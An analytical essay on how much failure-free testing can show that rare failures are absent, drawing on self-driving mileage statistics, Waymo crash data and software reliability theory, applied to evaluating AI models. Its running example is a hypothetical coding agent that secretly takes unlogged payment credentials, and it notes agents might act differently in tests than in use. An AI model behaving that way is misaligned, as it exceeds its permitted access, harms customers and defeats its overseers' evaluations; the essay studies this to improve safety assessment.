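# Proving rare failures absent: what vehicle mileage arguments and software testing offer for AI dispositions

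## What it takes to show that a failure is absent

Most testing looks for failures, but the decision to release a product depends on failures that have not happened yet. A car maker wants to know whether its automated driving system will ever run a red light in fog, and an aviation regulator wants to know whether flight software will ever put an aircraft into a dive. If such a failure is rare enough, a test programme of ordinary size will probably not produce it, even if the system is capable of it. Reliability engineers have long asked how much failure-free use supports a given claim, and for autonomous cars, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, put the answer in the hundreds of millions of miles. Software engineers have similarly asked what a finite set of test runs can show about a program.

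Developers of language models now have the same problem. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions of queries a day. A behaviour too rare to appear in the evaluation can therefore occur daily in use. The failure is also less familiar than a programming error, because it may be a tendency that came from training and that nobody wrote down.

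### Faults, failures and dispositions

A failure is an event in which a system does something it should not. A fault is a defect that produces failures under the right conditions, and a bug is a fault in software. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues add a third term between the two, error, for a wrong state inside the system that may or may not lead to a failure. They call a fault dormant until it causes an error, and counting failures does not reveal dormant faults. For example, a mistake in the part of a car's braking software that handles ice is a fault all summer but causes its first failure in winter.

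A language model's failure is as easy to describe as a car's. For example, a chatbot might give a user working instructions for making a poison gas. The fault is much harder to point to, because no programmer wrote a line that makes the chatbot comply. Its behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted. A more useful concept is a disposition, which is a stable tendency of a trained model to act in a certain way when certain conditions hold. A human driver who speeds through amber lights when late for work, for instance, will look careful to a passenger on a Sunday. Similarly, a language model might give up a correct answer whenever the user claims to be an expert.

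Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, confine their basic mathematics to programs whose output depends only on the input, so an input that causes a failure once will cause it every time. Language models differ from ordinary software because they usually sample their output at random, so the same query can produce a refusal in one test and compliance in the next. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a fixed query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. They found many queries for which this probability was above zero but below 1%.

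The trigger condition of a fault or disposition is the set of circumstances in which it shows itself. Ladkin and Littlewood describe critical software with a hidden maintenance mode. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, and the software then routinely fails at its proper job. An engineer who wants to reuse the software may not know the combination, although its maintainers do. For a language model the trigger condition could be a topic, a phrase in the prompt, or an opportunity such as a password in an open file.

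Exposure is the amount of use over which someone counts failures. For cars, the usual unit is the mile. For software, Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, prefer the time a processor spends executing the program, because software cannot fail unless it runs. For a language model, the natural unit is the query or task.

The amount of exposure doesn't show what kind of use it was, and ten thousand miles on dry motorway are poor evidence about driving in snow. The kind of use is described by the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs that a system meets in real use. The National Academies describe the population in statistical testing as every possible scenario of use, each with its proper frequency. A car's profile includes the share of its miles driven at night or in snow, and a chatbot's includes the share of its queries that ask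 for translations, medical advice or code. Ladkin and Littlewood require the past and future profiles to be identical before a past record can support a numerical claim about future use. They use the maintenance mode to show why, since the old record could match the new use in every input but one, and that one input would make the software fail.

Finally, a person or a program has to decide whether an observed output counts as a failure. Whatever makes this decision is called a test oracle, a term that Barr, Harman and colleagues trace to work by William Howden in 1978 (*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*). A crash is plainly a failure, but other outputs may have to be checked against a written specification or judged by a person. In one measurement, Jones and colleagues searched for a single keyword to decide whether an answer contained useful instructions for making a dangerous substance.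 This check is easy to run, but it would also count a safety warning that named the same ingredient.

### Three meanings of "absent"

A claim that a failure is absent may mean that the system cannot fail in this way at all, that the failure rate is below a stated number, or that no failure will occur in a stated amount of use. We will call these the perfection claim, the rate claim and the survival claim. In *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, Bertolino and Strigini (1998) give each its own probability and complain that people in the field often confuse them.

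A perfection claim is that a system contains no faults. It can be limited to faults that cause the failures that matter, so flight software with a misspelt menu may still be "perfect" with respect to crashes. Ordinary testing cannot establish such a claim because, as the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra put it, testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Support has to come from inspection of the design, mathematical proof, or the record of earlier programs that the same process produced. Even a correct proof leaves some doubt because, as Bertolino and Strigini note, it covers an abstract description of a program, while users depend on a physical machine that runs it.

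To support a rate claim, testers draw inputs according to the operational profile, run the system on them, and infer from the number of failures, even if it is zero, how high the failure rate could be. Such a claim limits how often failures occur but does not rule them out. In an example from Musa and Ackerman, a tester can properly say that the software might fail some day, but that, at a chosen level of confidence, the probability of 1,000 processor hours without a failure is at least 0.995. If failures arrive at a constant rate, that rate is at most about one failure per 200,000 hours.

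The specimen is already halfway to a survival claim, which is what a safety assessor usually wants. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, cite the standard for commercial aircraft, under which nobody should expect a catastrophic failure during the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type. Let θ be the probability of failure in one execution, and let the executions be independent of each other. The probability of getting through T executions without a failure is then

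(1 − θ)^T

and this falls towards zero as T grows, however small θ is. Bertolino and Strigini worked it out for three systems:

| System and period of use | Executions | No failure if θ = 1 in 1,000 | No failure if θ = 1 in 10 million | No failure if θ = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant protection system, 30 years | 60 | 94% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Flight-critical system, 400 airliners, 30 years | 3.6 million | about 0 | 69.8% | 99.6% |
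| Critical system in a million cars, 10 years | 3 billion | about 0 | about 0 | 5% |

The protection system has to act only about twice a year, so even a fairly modest failure rate gives it a good chance of never failing in service. The airliner's software can be ten thousand times more reliable per execution and still have a 30% chance of failing somewhere in the fleet. For the cars, a failure rate of one in a billion trips is not nearly low enough, and no realistic amount of test driving would demonstrate even that.

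At this point the perfection claim becomes attractive again. Suppose an assessor gives probability p to the software being free of the relevant faults. If it is free of them, it survives any amount of use. If it is faulty, it fails with probability θ each time. Rushby and colleagues add the two cases together, for n executions:

P(no failure in n executions) = p + (1 − p)(1 − θ)^n

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first does not depend on n. An assessor who can justify p = 0.99 may therefore predict at least a 99% chance of no failure over one flight or a billion. No feasible test of the failure rate could support that prediction for a large fleet.

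The value of p is hard to justify. Bertolino and Strigini, who favour allowing this kind of argument, admit that an assessor can seldom justify even a middling p unless the program is tiny and simple, and that almost nobody collects the statistics needed. Even when p is high, a program that turns out to be imperfect may fail often. The first delivered version of the Space Shuttle's software had a bug that would cause a synchronisation error in more than one in a hundred start-ups. The Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission, and a single realistic test would have exposed it. Testing is therefore worthwhile even for someone who argues mainly that a program is probably perfect.

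### A hypothetical coding agent

The following invented case, with round numbers, gives different methods the same problem to work on. A company offers a coding agent, a language model with tools for reading files, editing code and running commands. Users send it 100 million tasks a month. In one task in a million, the agent comes across a payment credential, such as the secret key to a shop's card-processing account, and no log would record its access. In half of those tasks it takes the credential, although the task does not call for it. In all the remaining tasks it behaves as it should.

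The trigger condition thus arises in about 100 tasks a month, and the agent takes a credential about 50 times a month. Per task, the failure rate is half of one in a million, or 5 in 10 million. Before release the company runs an evaluation of 10,000 tasks, drawn from exactly the profile of real use. The chance that the evaluation contains at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.0000005)^10,000 ≈ 0.5%

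so about 199 such evaluations in 200 would come out clean. In 99 out of 100 the agent would never even meet an unlogged credential. Once in service it would get through 2 million tasks between failures on average, which at this volume is a little over 14 hours.

For this agent, the perfection claim is false. The rate claim, "fewer than one failure in a million tasks", is true and would look respectable in a release document. The survival claim is almost certainly false even for a single month, because the chance of a month without a failure is about 2 in 10^22. For a 90% chance of a failure-free month, the company would need a failure rate of about one in a billion tasks, nearly 500 times lower than the real one.

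The failure rate also depends partly on the customer. If a payments firm's files put such a credential in the agent's way in one task in a thousand, the firm would see an average of one failure in every 2,000 tasks, even though the agent itself had not changed. The agent's disposition is the same for every customer, and it is strong, since the agent fails in half the tasks where it comes across such a credential. A tester who ran one of those tasks ten times would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of missing the behaviour, provided that the agent acted in the test as it does in use. Nearly all the difficulty is in finding such a task.

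### Three questions for any method

Testers can sample a method's test inputs from real use or invent them. If they sample, the trigger condition appears at its natural rate, which for the coding agent is once in a million tasks. If they invent the inputs, the result depends on what they think of. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a case in which a developer assured assessors that a piece of software did not use satellite positioning signals. The assessors were suspicious and switched on a jammer anyway, and the software soon stopped working properly. Records of normal operation might not have included that test.

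A method also needs a way to recognise failures. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct behaviour. An unsound oracle is dangerous for claims of absence because it records failures as successes, and more testing then only lengthens the false record. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore require perfect failure detection before anyone applies the statistics, including detection of failures that other failures hide. The coding agent's failure is hard to detect by construction, since an oracle that reads access logs will find nothing and a reviewer who looks only at the finished code may find it excellent.

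The hardest part is justifying the step from tested cases to untested ones. An engineer who has loaded a bridge with forty tonnes can trust it with thirty, because the bridge's response changes smoothly with the load. Software gives no such assurance, since a successful run and a failure may differ by only one input bit out of thousands, as Musa and Ackerman observe. Bertolino and Strigini, in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, write that testers often move arbitrarily from a finite series of results to a belief about future reliability. Random sampling from the operational profile justifies the step statistically until the profile changes, and a proof justifies it logically for as long as its assumptions hold. For the coding agent, a typical clean evaluation consists of 10,000 tasks in which there was no unlogged credential to take, so a method has to give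 some reason why good conduct in those tasks is evidence about conduct when there is one.

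## How many failure-free miles are enough

Google's self-driving cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015. They were in 11 crashes, two of which injured someone and none of which killed anyone. Researchers comparing this record with human driving could draw some conclusions about minor damage but none about injuries or deaths, which are too rare to assess over 1.3 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles would be enough, using American drivers as the benchmark. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

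The number of miles needed depends on what they are meant to show. A fleet might need to show that its failure rate is below a benchmark by driving without any failure, estimate that rate to within, say, 20%, or show that it is better than human drivers by some margin. For deaths, estimating the rate to within 20% or showing a 20% improvement takes roughly 30 to 40 times as many miles as the failure-free test, so a figure from the report is hard to interpret without knowing which task it refers to.

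### The bound from a clean record

Let F be the probability of a failure in one mile and R = 1 − F. As with the executions in the first section, the chance of n miles without a failure is then R^n, provided that the miles are alike and independent. Now suppose that a fleet's true failure rate is exactly the benchmark rate. A clean run of n miles is then possible but becomes less likely as n grows, and for any worse fleet it is less likely still. Once R^n has fallen to 5%, a tester who sees a clean run can reject the benchmark rate, and every higher rate, with 95% confidence. In general the confidence is

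C = 1 − R^n

To find the mileage for a chosen confidence, move R^n to one side, take logarithms and divide:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For deaths, F is 0.0000000109. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0 and the logarithm of R is about −0.0000000109, so n is 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock imagine a test fleet of 100 cars that drive day and night, all year, at an average of 25 miles per hour. The fleet would cover 21.9 million miles a year and would need about twelve and a half years to drive 275 million miles.

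There is a shortcut that makes the formula usable without a calculator. When F is small, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, so n is about 3/F. Turned round, this gives the failure-free bound, the highest failure rate that is still compatible, at the stated confidence, with a test that saw no failures:

F ≤ 3/n (95% confidence)

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A thousand trials without a failure support a claim of at most 3 failures in 1,000, and a million support a claim of at most 3 in a million. The 3 applies at 95% confidence. At 99% it becomes 4.6, which raises the number of death-free miles required to about 420 million. At 50%, a level car makers sometimes accept for components, it is 0.7, and 64 million miles would be enough.

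The 95% confidence level means that a fleet with a death rate at or above the benchmark would produce a record this clean at most 5% of the time. It does not mean the fleet has a 95% probability of being safer than the benchmark. Calculating that probability requires a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a prior belief about the fleet's death rate. For planning a test, it matters more that a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, because the mileage was chosen to give that chance. To have a 90% chance of passing, a fleet would need a death rate about 28 times lower than the human one, so a developer who expects to demonstrate a rate this way needs a product that is much safer than that rate.

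### Where the billions come from

The larger figures arise because real fleets have failures. Suppose a fleet has x failures in n miles. The natural estimate of its rate is x/n, and chance alone makes a count of rare events vary by about √x. For reasonably large counts (Kalra and Paddock suggest more than 30) the 95% confidence interval is therefore

(x ± 1.96 √x) / n

As a fraction of the estimated failure rate, the margin of error is 1.96/√x, where x is the number of failures observed. More miles narrow the margin only by producing more failures. To reach a margin of δ, the tester has to observe (1.96/δ)² failures. For a 20% margin that is 96 deaths, and at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to expect that many. The hypothetical 100 cars would take about 400 years to drive that far.

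Showing an improvement over human drivers is a significance test. Let H be the human rate and suppose that the fleet's true rate is lower by a fraction A. The tester wants to reject the hypothesis that the fleet is no better than H. For the mileage at which this should just succeed, Kalra and Paddock give a formula that simplifies to

n = (1 − A)/A² × z²/H

where z is 1.645 for a one-sided test at 95% confidence. With A = 20% this comes to about 5 billion miles. But the test would then miss the improvement half the time, because the observed count is as likely to fall on the wrong side of the line as on the right one. The chance of detecting a real improvement is the power of the test. To raise it to 80%, one adds 0.842 to z, and the mileage rises to more than 11 billion.

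Because A² is in the denominator, the required mileage rises steeply as the improvement gets smaller. If the fleet were 5% better than human drivers, it would need 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving for the imaginary fleet. By the same formula, a fleet that halved the death rate would need about a tenth of the 11 billion miles, although the approximation becomes rough with so few deaths.

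| What the miles are to show (95% confidence) | Deaths, 1.09 per 100 million miles | Reported injuries, 77 per 100 million | Reported crashes, 190 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, after no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one, at 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

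The "billions of miles" figure applies to measuring the death rate precisely or showing a small improvement in it. With a perfect record, hundreds of millions of miles would be enough for deaths, and only a few million for injuries and crashes.

All of these figures treat the human rate as a known constant, but it changes over time and is only partly measured. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, mostly because vehicles improved, and people report only some of their injuries and crashes. The rate also depends on who counts as a driver. Motorcyclists die at about 20 times the overall rate, so leaving them out lowers the benchmark and raises the mileage needed. Kalra and Paddock conclude that an accurate comparison would need still more miles. They also mention that fewer miles would be enough to show only that the cars are no more than slightly worse than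 people.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Google's project became the robotaxi company Waymo, and its fleet has since reached the scale that Kalra and Paddock treated as out of reach for testing. Waymo reported 220.6 million miles without a human driver to the end of March 2026. Its latest total, to the end of June, is 271.3 million, according to Waymo. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on the same kinds of street in five areas (Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta), whoever was at fault:

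| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

All three differences are statistically significant when the five areas are combined. In the last row, Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a difference that chance can't plausibly explain. Detecting an 82% improvement in injuries takes far fewer miles than the 161 million given in the table above for a 20% improvement.

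Whether a subset of the data reaches statistical significance depends on the number of events. Waymo (2026) claimed significance for injuries and airbag deployments in Atlanta after 5.4 million miles there. Over those miles, human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Waymo had none, but that difference is not significant, because human drivers would also have had none about 30% of the time. Across all areas, the difference in head-on crashes with airbag deployments (9, against 13 expected) is not significant either.

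Nearly all the uncertainty in comparing Waymo with human drivers comes from Waymo's small number of crashes, so it makes little difference that Americans drive trillions of miles and Waymo only hundreds of millions. Waymo illustrates this with an earlier record of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. Its advantage would have been significant even if the human benchmark had rested on 10 million miles, and the margin of error hardly changed once the benchmark exceeded 100 million. Small numbers are also why Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths. It says it has not driven enough miles to detect a difference, and for now it counts deaths together with serious injuries.

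These are the company's own analyses, though it publishes the data behind them. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research body of American car insurers, published an outside check, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its researchers took the crash reports that operators of automated cars filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes. They then judged which of the remaining 736 a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% qualified, and 64 of these involved Waymo's driverless cars. Over about 50 million miles, that is a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, close to the company's own figure.

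Results vary by city, with 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo claims a 90% reduction for San Francisco, but that figure covers injury crashes over a longer period. The overall reduction looks solid to me despite doubts about any one city, but its size depends a good deal on which events count as crashes and which human miles are used for comparison.

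Part of the gap in injuries also arises because robotaxis often drive empty, with no occupants to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort the federal crash reports by type and found that about half of the driverless cars had nobody inside when they crashed. Among crashes severe enough for the comparison, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, against 66% of crashes with human drivers. The share was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty seats account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. This does not undo Waymo's advantage, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the seat, and the company's reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injuries.

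### Deaths in Waymo's record

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the 275 million that the RAND calculation requires to demonstrate a death rate below the human one, but the calculation also requires that no deaths occur in those miles, and Waymo's include deaths. Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) reports that in January 2025 a human driver in a Tesla caused a pile-up in San Francisco that involved an empty Waymo and killed a 27-year-old man. Later that year a motorcyclist in Arizona hit a Waymo, fell into the road and died. A third person died in Dallas in August 2026, after the period covered by the mileage. According to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), another car hit the man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved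 in more crashes* (2026) lists the same three crashes and reports that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them.

A record with failures can still support a bound, but it takes more miles. In place of the chance of no failures, the tester uses the chance of at most k failures and asks when it falls to 5%. For the benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the requirement grows as follows:

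| Deaths in the record | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

With two deaths by the end of June, Waymo had driven less than half the miles it would need to show that its death rate is below the human one. The human rate would produce about three deaths on average in the 271.3 million miles it had driven, and a fleet with exactly that rate would have two or fewer about 43% of the time. Waymo's record is therefore compatible with a death rate well below the human one or no better than it.

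Excluding deaths for which Waymo was not to blame would leave its record clean, but the same rule would have to apply to the human drivers in the benchmark, many of whose fatal crashes were also someone else's fault. If this removed half of the benchmark deaths, the failure-free mileage needed would double to 550 million. Counting every death avoids this adjustment, but it also counts deaths caused by other people's driving against Waymo.

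Even then the comparison is rough. The national figure counts people killed per mile driven by all vehicles, including those on motorways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets. The units also differ. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has had one crash in 100 miles. A single company's fleet is like one of those cars, so a benchmark that counts crashes per total miles driven makes it look worse than it is. A proper test would need a local rate of involvement in fatal crashes.

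### A hundred cars or a hundred thousand

The estimate that driving 8.8 billion miles would take 400 years assumes a test fleet of 100 cars. On a mailing list for system-safety engineers in December 2025, Derek Jones, who writes on evidence-based software engineering, called the calculation silly and reasonably asked why the fleet should be so small. With 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, the same distance would take 14 years.

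The arithmetic is correct, but the formulas give miles, and the number of years depends on the assumed fleet. In 2016, a fleet of 100 cars was larger than any Kalra and Paddock knew of. Ten years later, the French technology site Clubic reported that Waymo had more than 4,000 cars, and the company drives over 4 million miles a week. At that rate, 275 million miles would take about 16 months, but 8.8 billion would still take about 42 years.

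Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the objection changes the question. Kalra and Paddock ask what test driving can show before the vehicles are allowed onto the roads in large numbers, and a fleet of 100 is a fair assumption for that purpose. Whether vehicles that have already driven for years in large numbers have turned out to be safe is a different question. He makes a comparison with airliners. The American aviation regulator can see from past statistics that most large types have had few accidents, but when it certifies a new type, it has to judge whether that type will do as well or will be one of the rare ones that kill many passengers before engineers fix the design.

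I think Strigini has the better of this exchange.

A fleet of a hundred thousand cars on public roads is too large to count as a test, and passengers and the people around them bear the risk while the cars collect the evidence. At the human death rate, about 96 people would die over the 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate requires that many deaths. A larger fleet would cover the miles sooner, but the estimate would still require the same number of deaths.

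Waymo similarly uses its crash statistics as a check after the fact. It uses a separate process, with a written safety case, to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. The statistics pool miles from many software versions, and each new version or city again raises the question of whether the earlier miles still count as evidence.

Jones also points out that automated cars cannot drive drunk, which removes a large cause of fatal crashes before any testing. Strigini accepts that nobody would build such a car without precautions that justify some confidence in advance. The failure-free bound does not account for that confidence. He still finds the calculation useful because it assumes the most favourable conditions, with no changes to the car or its use, and a claim that fails even under those conditions is too strong.

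### Tasks instead of miles

For the coding agent from the first section, we count tasks instead of miles. Its true failure rate is 5 in 10 million. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, the company would need 3/0.0000005, or about 6 million, tasks without a failure. That is 600 times the size of its evaluation, but less than two days of the agent's normal traffic. If the evaluation of 10,000 tasks found no failures, it would show only that the rate is at most about 3 in 10,000, with the same confidence. At 100 million tasks a month, that limit allows up to 30,000 stolen credentials a month, while the true number is 50.

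In the larger test of 6 million tasks, the agent would take three credentials on average, with only a 5% chance of taking none. This is a good result for the company if somebody notices the thefts, because a test of that size would very likely expose the behaviour. If the test oracle checks only the access logs, the company will record 6 million successes and publish a bound that is about right only by coincidence.

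The other calculations carry over as well:

| What the company wants to show | Tasks needed | Equivalent in traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at most 5 in 10 million, after no failures | 6 million | under 2 days |
| Rate to within 20% | 192 million | about 2 months |
| A new version 20% better than this one, at 80% power | 247 million | about 2.5 months |
| A 90% chance of a month without failures, after no failures | 2.8 billion | about 28 months |

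The last row connects the rate claim to the survival claim. For any system, 95% confidence in a 90% chance of no failures over a given period requires a failure-free record about 28 times as long as that period. A company that ships a new model every few months will never accumulate such a record from ordinary service.

Model developers have one advantage over car makers. They can run thousands of copies of an agent at once in an artificial environment, with credentials that give no access to real systems, so much of the exposure can happen before release without putting anyone at risk. Strigini's distinction between evidence before approval and a record afterwards then matters less, provided that the agent treats the artificial tasks like real ones.

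It is less clear that a task is the right unit. The formula works for miles because one mile of driving is fairly interchangeable with another, at least on the same mix of roads. A coding task may be a one-line correction or several hours of work with hundreds of commands, and the longer task gives the agent more chances to come across a credential. Counting commands or hours would correct for length, but repeated runs of one task would still not be independent trials. If the task contains no credential, 1,000 runs will all be clean for that reason, and they provide little more evidence about this failure than one run.

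One could also count the agent's encounters with unlogged credentials. By the rule of three, about 300 encounters without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the agent takes the credential in at most 1% of such encounters. In ordinary traffic, though, 300 encounters take about three months, and a tester who wants them sooner has to know what kind of situation to construct. Bounding the number of failures in service also requires an estimate of how often encounters happen.

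An AI equivalent of the human driving benchmark is harder to find than an equivalent of the mile. A death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles is useful partly because police, hospitals and transport authorities have been counting for decades, and partly because people already live with that risk. Human programmers presumably steal credentials too, but a company that wanted to use them as a benchmark would need to know how many thefts they commit per task, with theft defined the same way and equally likely to be detected. The research on Waymo shows that such comparisons take a lot of work even with good records. IIHS could calculate a rate for Waymo only because the company voluntarily discloses its mileage. Other operators have to report their crashes but not their miles, so nobody can work out their rates. A count of incidents involving AI agents can't be turned into a rate either if developers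 don't disclose how many tasks the agents performed.

The previous version of the model is an easier benchmark, because the company has the data for both. It can show that the new version is no worse, or somewhat better, but that offers little reassurance if the old one stole 50 credentials a month. The remaining option is to set an absolute limit, as aviation does, by dividing the acceptable amount of harm by the expected use. If the company would tolerate one stolen credential a month, the limit would be one theft per 100 million tasks, and demonstrating it would take 300 million tasks without a theft.

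## What prior evidence adds to a clean record

The failure-free bound leaves out what engineers knew before the test began, such as how they built the system and what reviewers found in it. For software that flies airliners, this knowledge has to provide most of the evidence of safety. Regulators usually interpret the requirement for such software as a catastrophic failure probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or less.

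### One failure in a billion hours

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for a target of this kind. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or one failure in about 10 billion hours. A single copy would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before failing. Ten copies would need 114,000 years, and they thought such systems were usually too expensive to test more than ten. Even 10,000 copies would need 114 years to produce one failure, which is hardly enough to estimate a rate from.

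The amount of testing needed depends on how often the system receives inputs, as well as on the target. A flight-control computer takes in about ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in ten hours, so its chance of failure on each input has to be below 3 in 10^15. If a system received only one input a month, and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, showing that it met the same target would take 16 days. Small programs can be even easier to test. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) estimates that a modest 32-core computer could try every possible input to a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags within a day.

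Developers usually test a program, fix the bugs they find and test again. A reliability-growth model extrapolates the falling failure rate to the final version. Butler and Finelli tried this on six experimental programs. In one, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth, and on the fitted curve each fix cuts it to about a quarter. On that curve, reaching the flight target would require 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other programs, finding the last bug needed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

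Littlewood (2000) argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the latest fix may have introduced a new fault, and that the record from before the fix contains no evidence about it. This objection applies even to modest targets. He would treat the repaired program as new and count only the clean running since the repair. A developer who retrains a coding agent after catching it with a credential has at least as much reason to restart the count, since retraining can change the agent's behaviour in situations unrelated to credentials.

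### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

Debugging also improves reliability more slowly as it goes on. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood describes, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, from 6,380 to 74,364 seconds, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 seconds.

This happens because faults differ enormously in how often they appear, and testers tend to find the frequent ones first. In a 1984 analysis of problem reports from large IBM systems, E. N. Adams sorted the faults of nine products by the average running time before each would appear. Littlewood reproduces the figures, and the table below shows those for the first product, which is typical. The last column follows from the other two, since a fault that appears ten times as often causes ten times as many failures.

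| Average running time before the fault appears | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,600 years | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| 160 years | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| 19 months | 0.7% | 42.5% |

About a third of the faults would each appear once in 5,000 years on a single machine. Together they cause less than 1% of the failures, so removing one of them makes almost no difference to a single customer. But a vendor with 5,000 machines in service would still see each of them about once a year. The coding agent's disposition is similar. Someone who gave the agent 100 tasks a day would wait about 55 years, on average, for it to take a credential, but across all its tasks the company has a theft every 14 hours.

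Adams studied mainframe software from over forty years ago, so we shouldn't expect his percentages to hold for language models. But his data show that a developer can't assume a remaining fault would cause failures often enough to turn up in a test.

### Three programs and a vote

Hardware engineers reach very low failure rates by duplicating parts, and some software engineers hoped to do the same with programs. Separate teams write several versions from one specification, and the system uses the majority output. Suppose each of three versions is wrong on one execution in a million (p = 10^-6), a rate that testers can check. If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least two are wrong together is about 3p², or 3 in 10^12. At one execution a second, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. But if the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, Butler and Finelli show that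 the chance of failure could be as high as about 1% an hour.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions and a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

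One reason is that programmers make similar mistakes. Littlewood adds a less obvious one, that some inputs are harder than others for everybody. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each version gets a tenth of the hard ones wrong and all the easy ones right. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, two given versions would fail together on one input in a million, but they fail together on one in 10,000, even if the teams never spoke to each other.

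A longer experiment would not settle the matter for very reliable systems. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and joint failures came once in 10 million hours, a test could run for 100 years and probably see no joint failure. The versions would then appear to fail independently, but assuming that they do would put the system's failure rate hundreds of times too low. Littlewood accepts that several versions are usually more reliable than one, but nobody knows by how much in a given case. The same doubt applies if the company has a second language model review the coding agent's work, because two models trained on much the same text may well overlook the same things.

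### What a clean record allows an assessor to believe

Also in 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used Bayesian reasoning to ask how far a clean record should change an assessor's prior beliefs. They found that an assessor who has little prior knowledge and has seen t hours without failure can claim only about an even chance of another t hours without failure.

The derivation is short. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, its chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). The assessor doesn't know λ and so averages over its possible values. With equal weight on every value from zero upwards, the average is

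∫ e^(−λt) dλ = 1/t

and for t + s hours it is 1/(t + s). The chance of surviving s more hours, given t clean ones, is the second average divided by the first:

P(s more clean hours | t clean hours) = t/(t + s)

When s equals t, this is a half. For a 90% chance, the record has to be nine times as long as the period ahead. (The factor of 28 in the previous section is larger because it asks for 95% confidence that the chance of survival is at least 90%.)

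The prior behind this result is odd because it gives as much weight to rates between 1,000,000 and 1,000,001 failures an hour as to rates between zero and one, and its total weight is infinite. Other priors that look just as uninformative give different answers. With weights proportional to 1/√λ, for instance, the chance of another t hours without failure is 71%. Under either prior, a clean record supports predictions over periods of similar length, but very little beyond that.

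After 10,000 clean tasks, the assessor would give the coding agent an even chance of completing the next evaluation's 10,000 tasks without a failure and about one chance in 10,000 of a clean month. The true chances are 99.5% and 2 in 10^22. The assessor underestimates the first and greatly overestimates the second because the calculation averages over every possible failure rate, while the agent has only one.

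Strigini wrote in 2025 that flying airliners before certification added almost nothing to what their makers could already claim. Making a strong claim therefore requires a strong prior.

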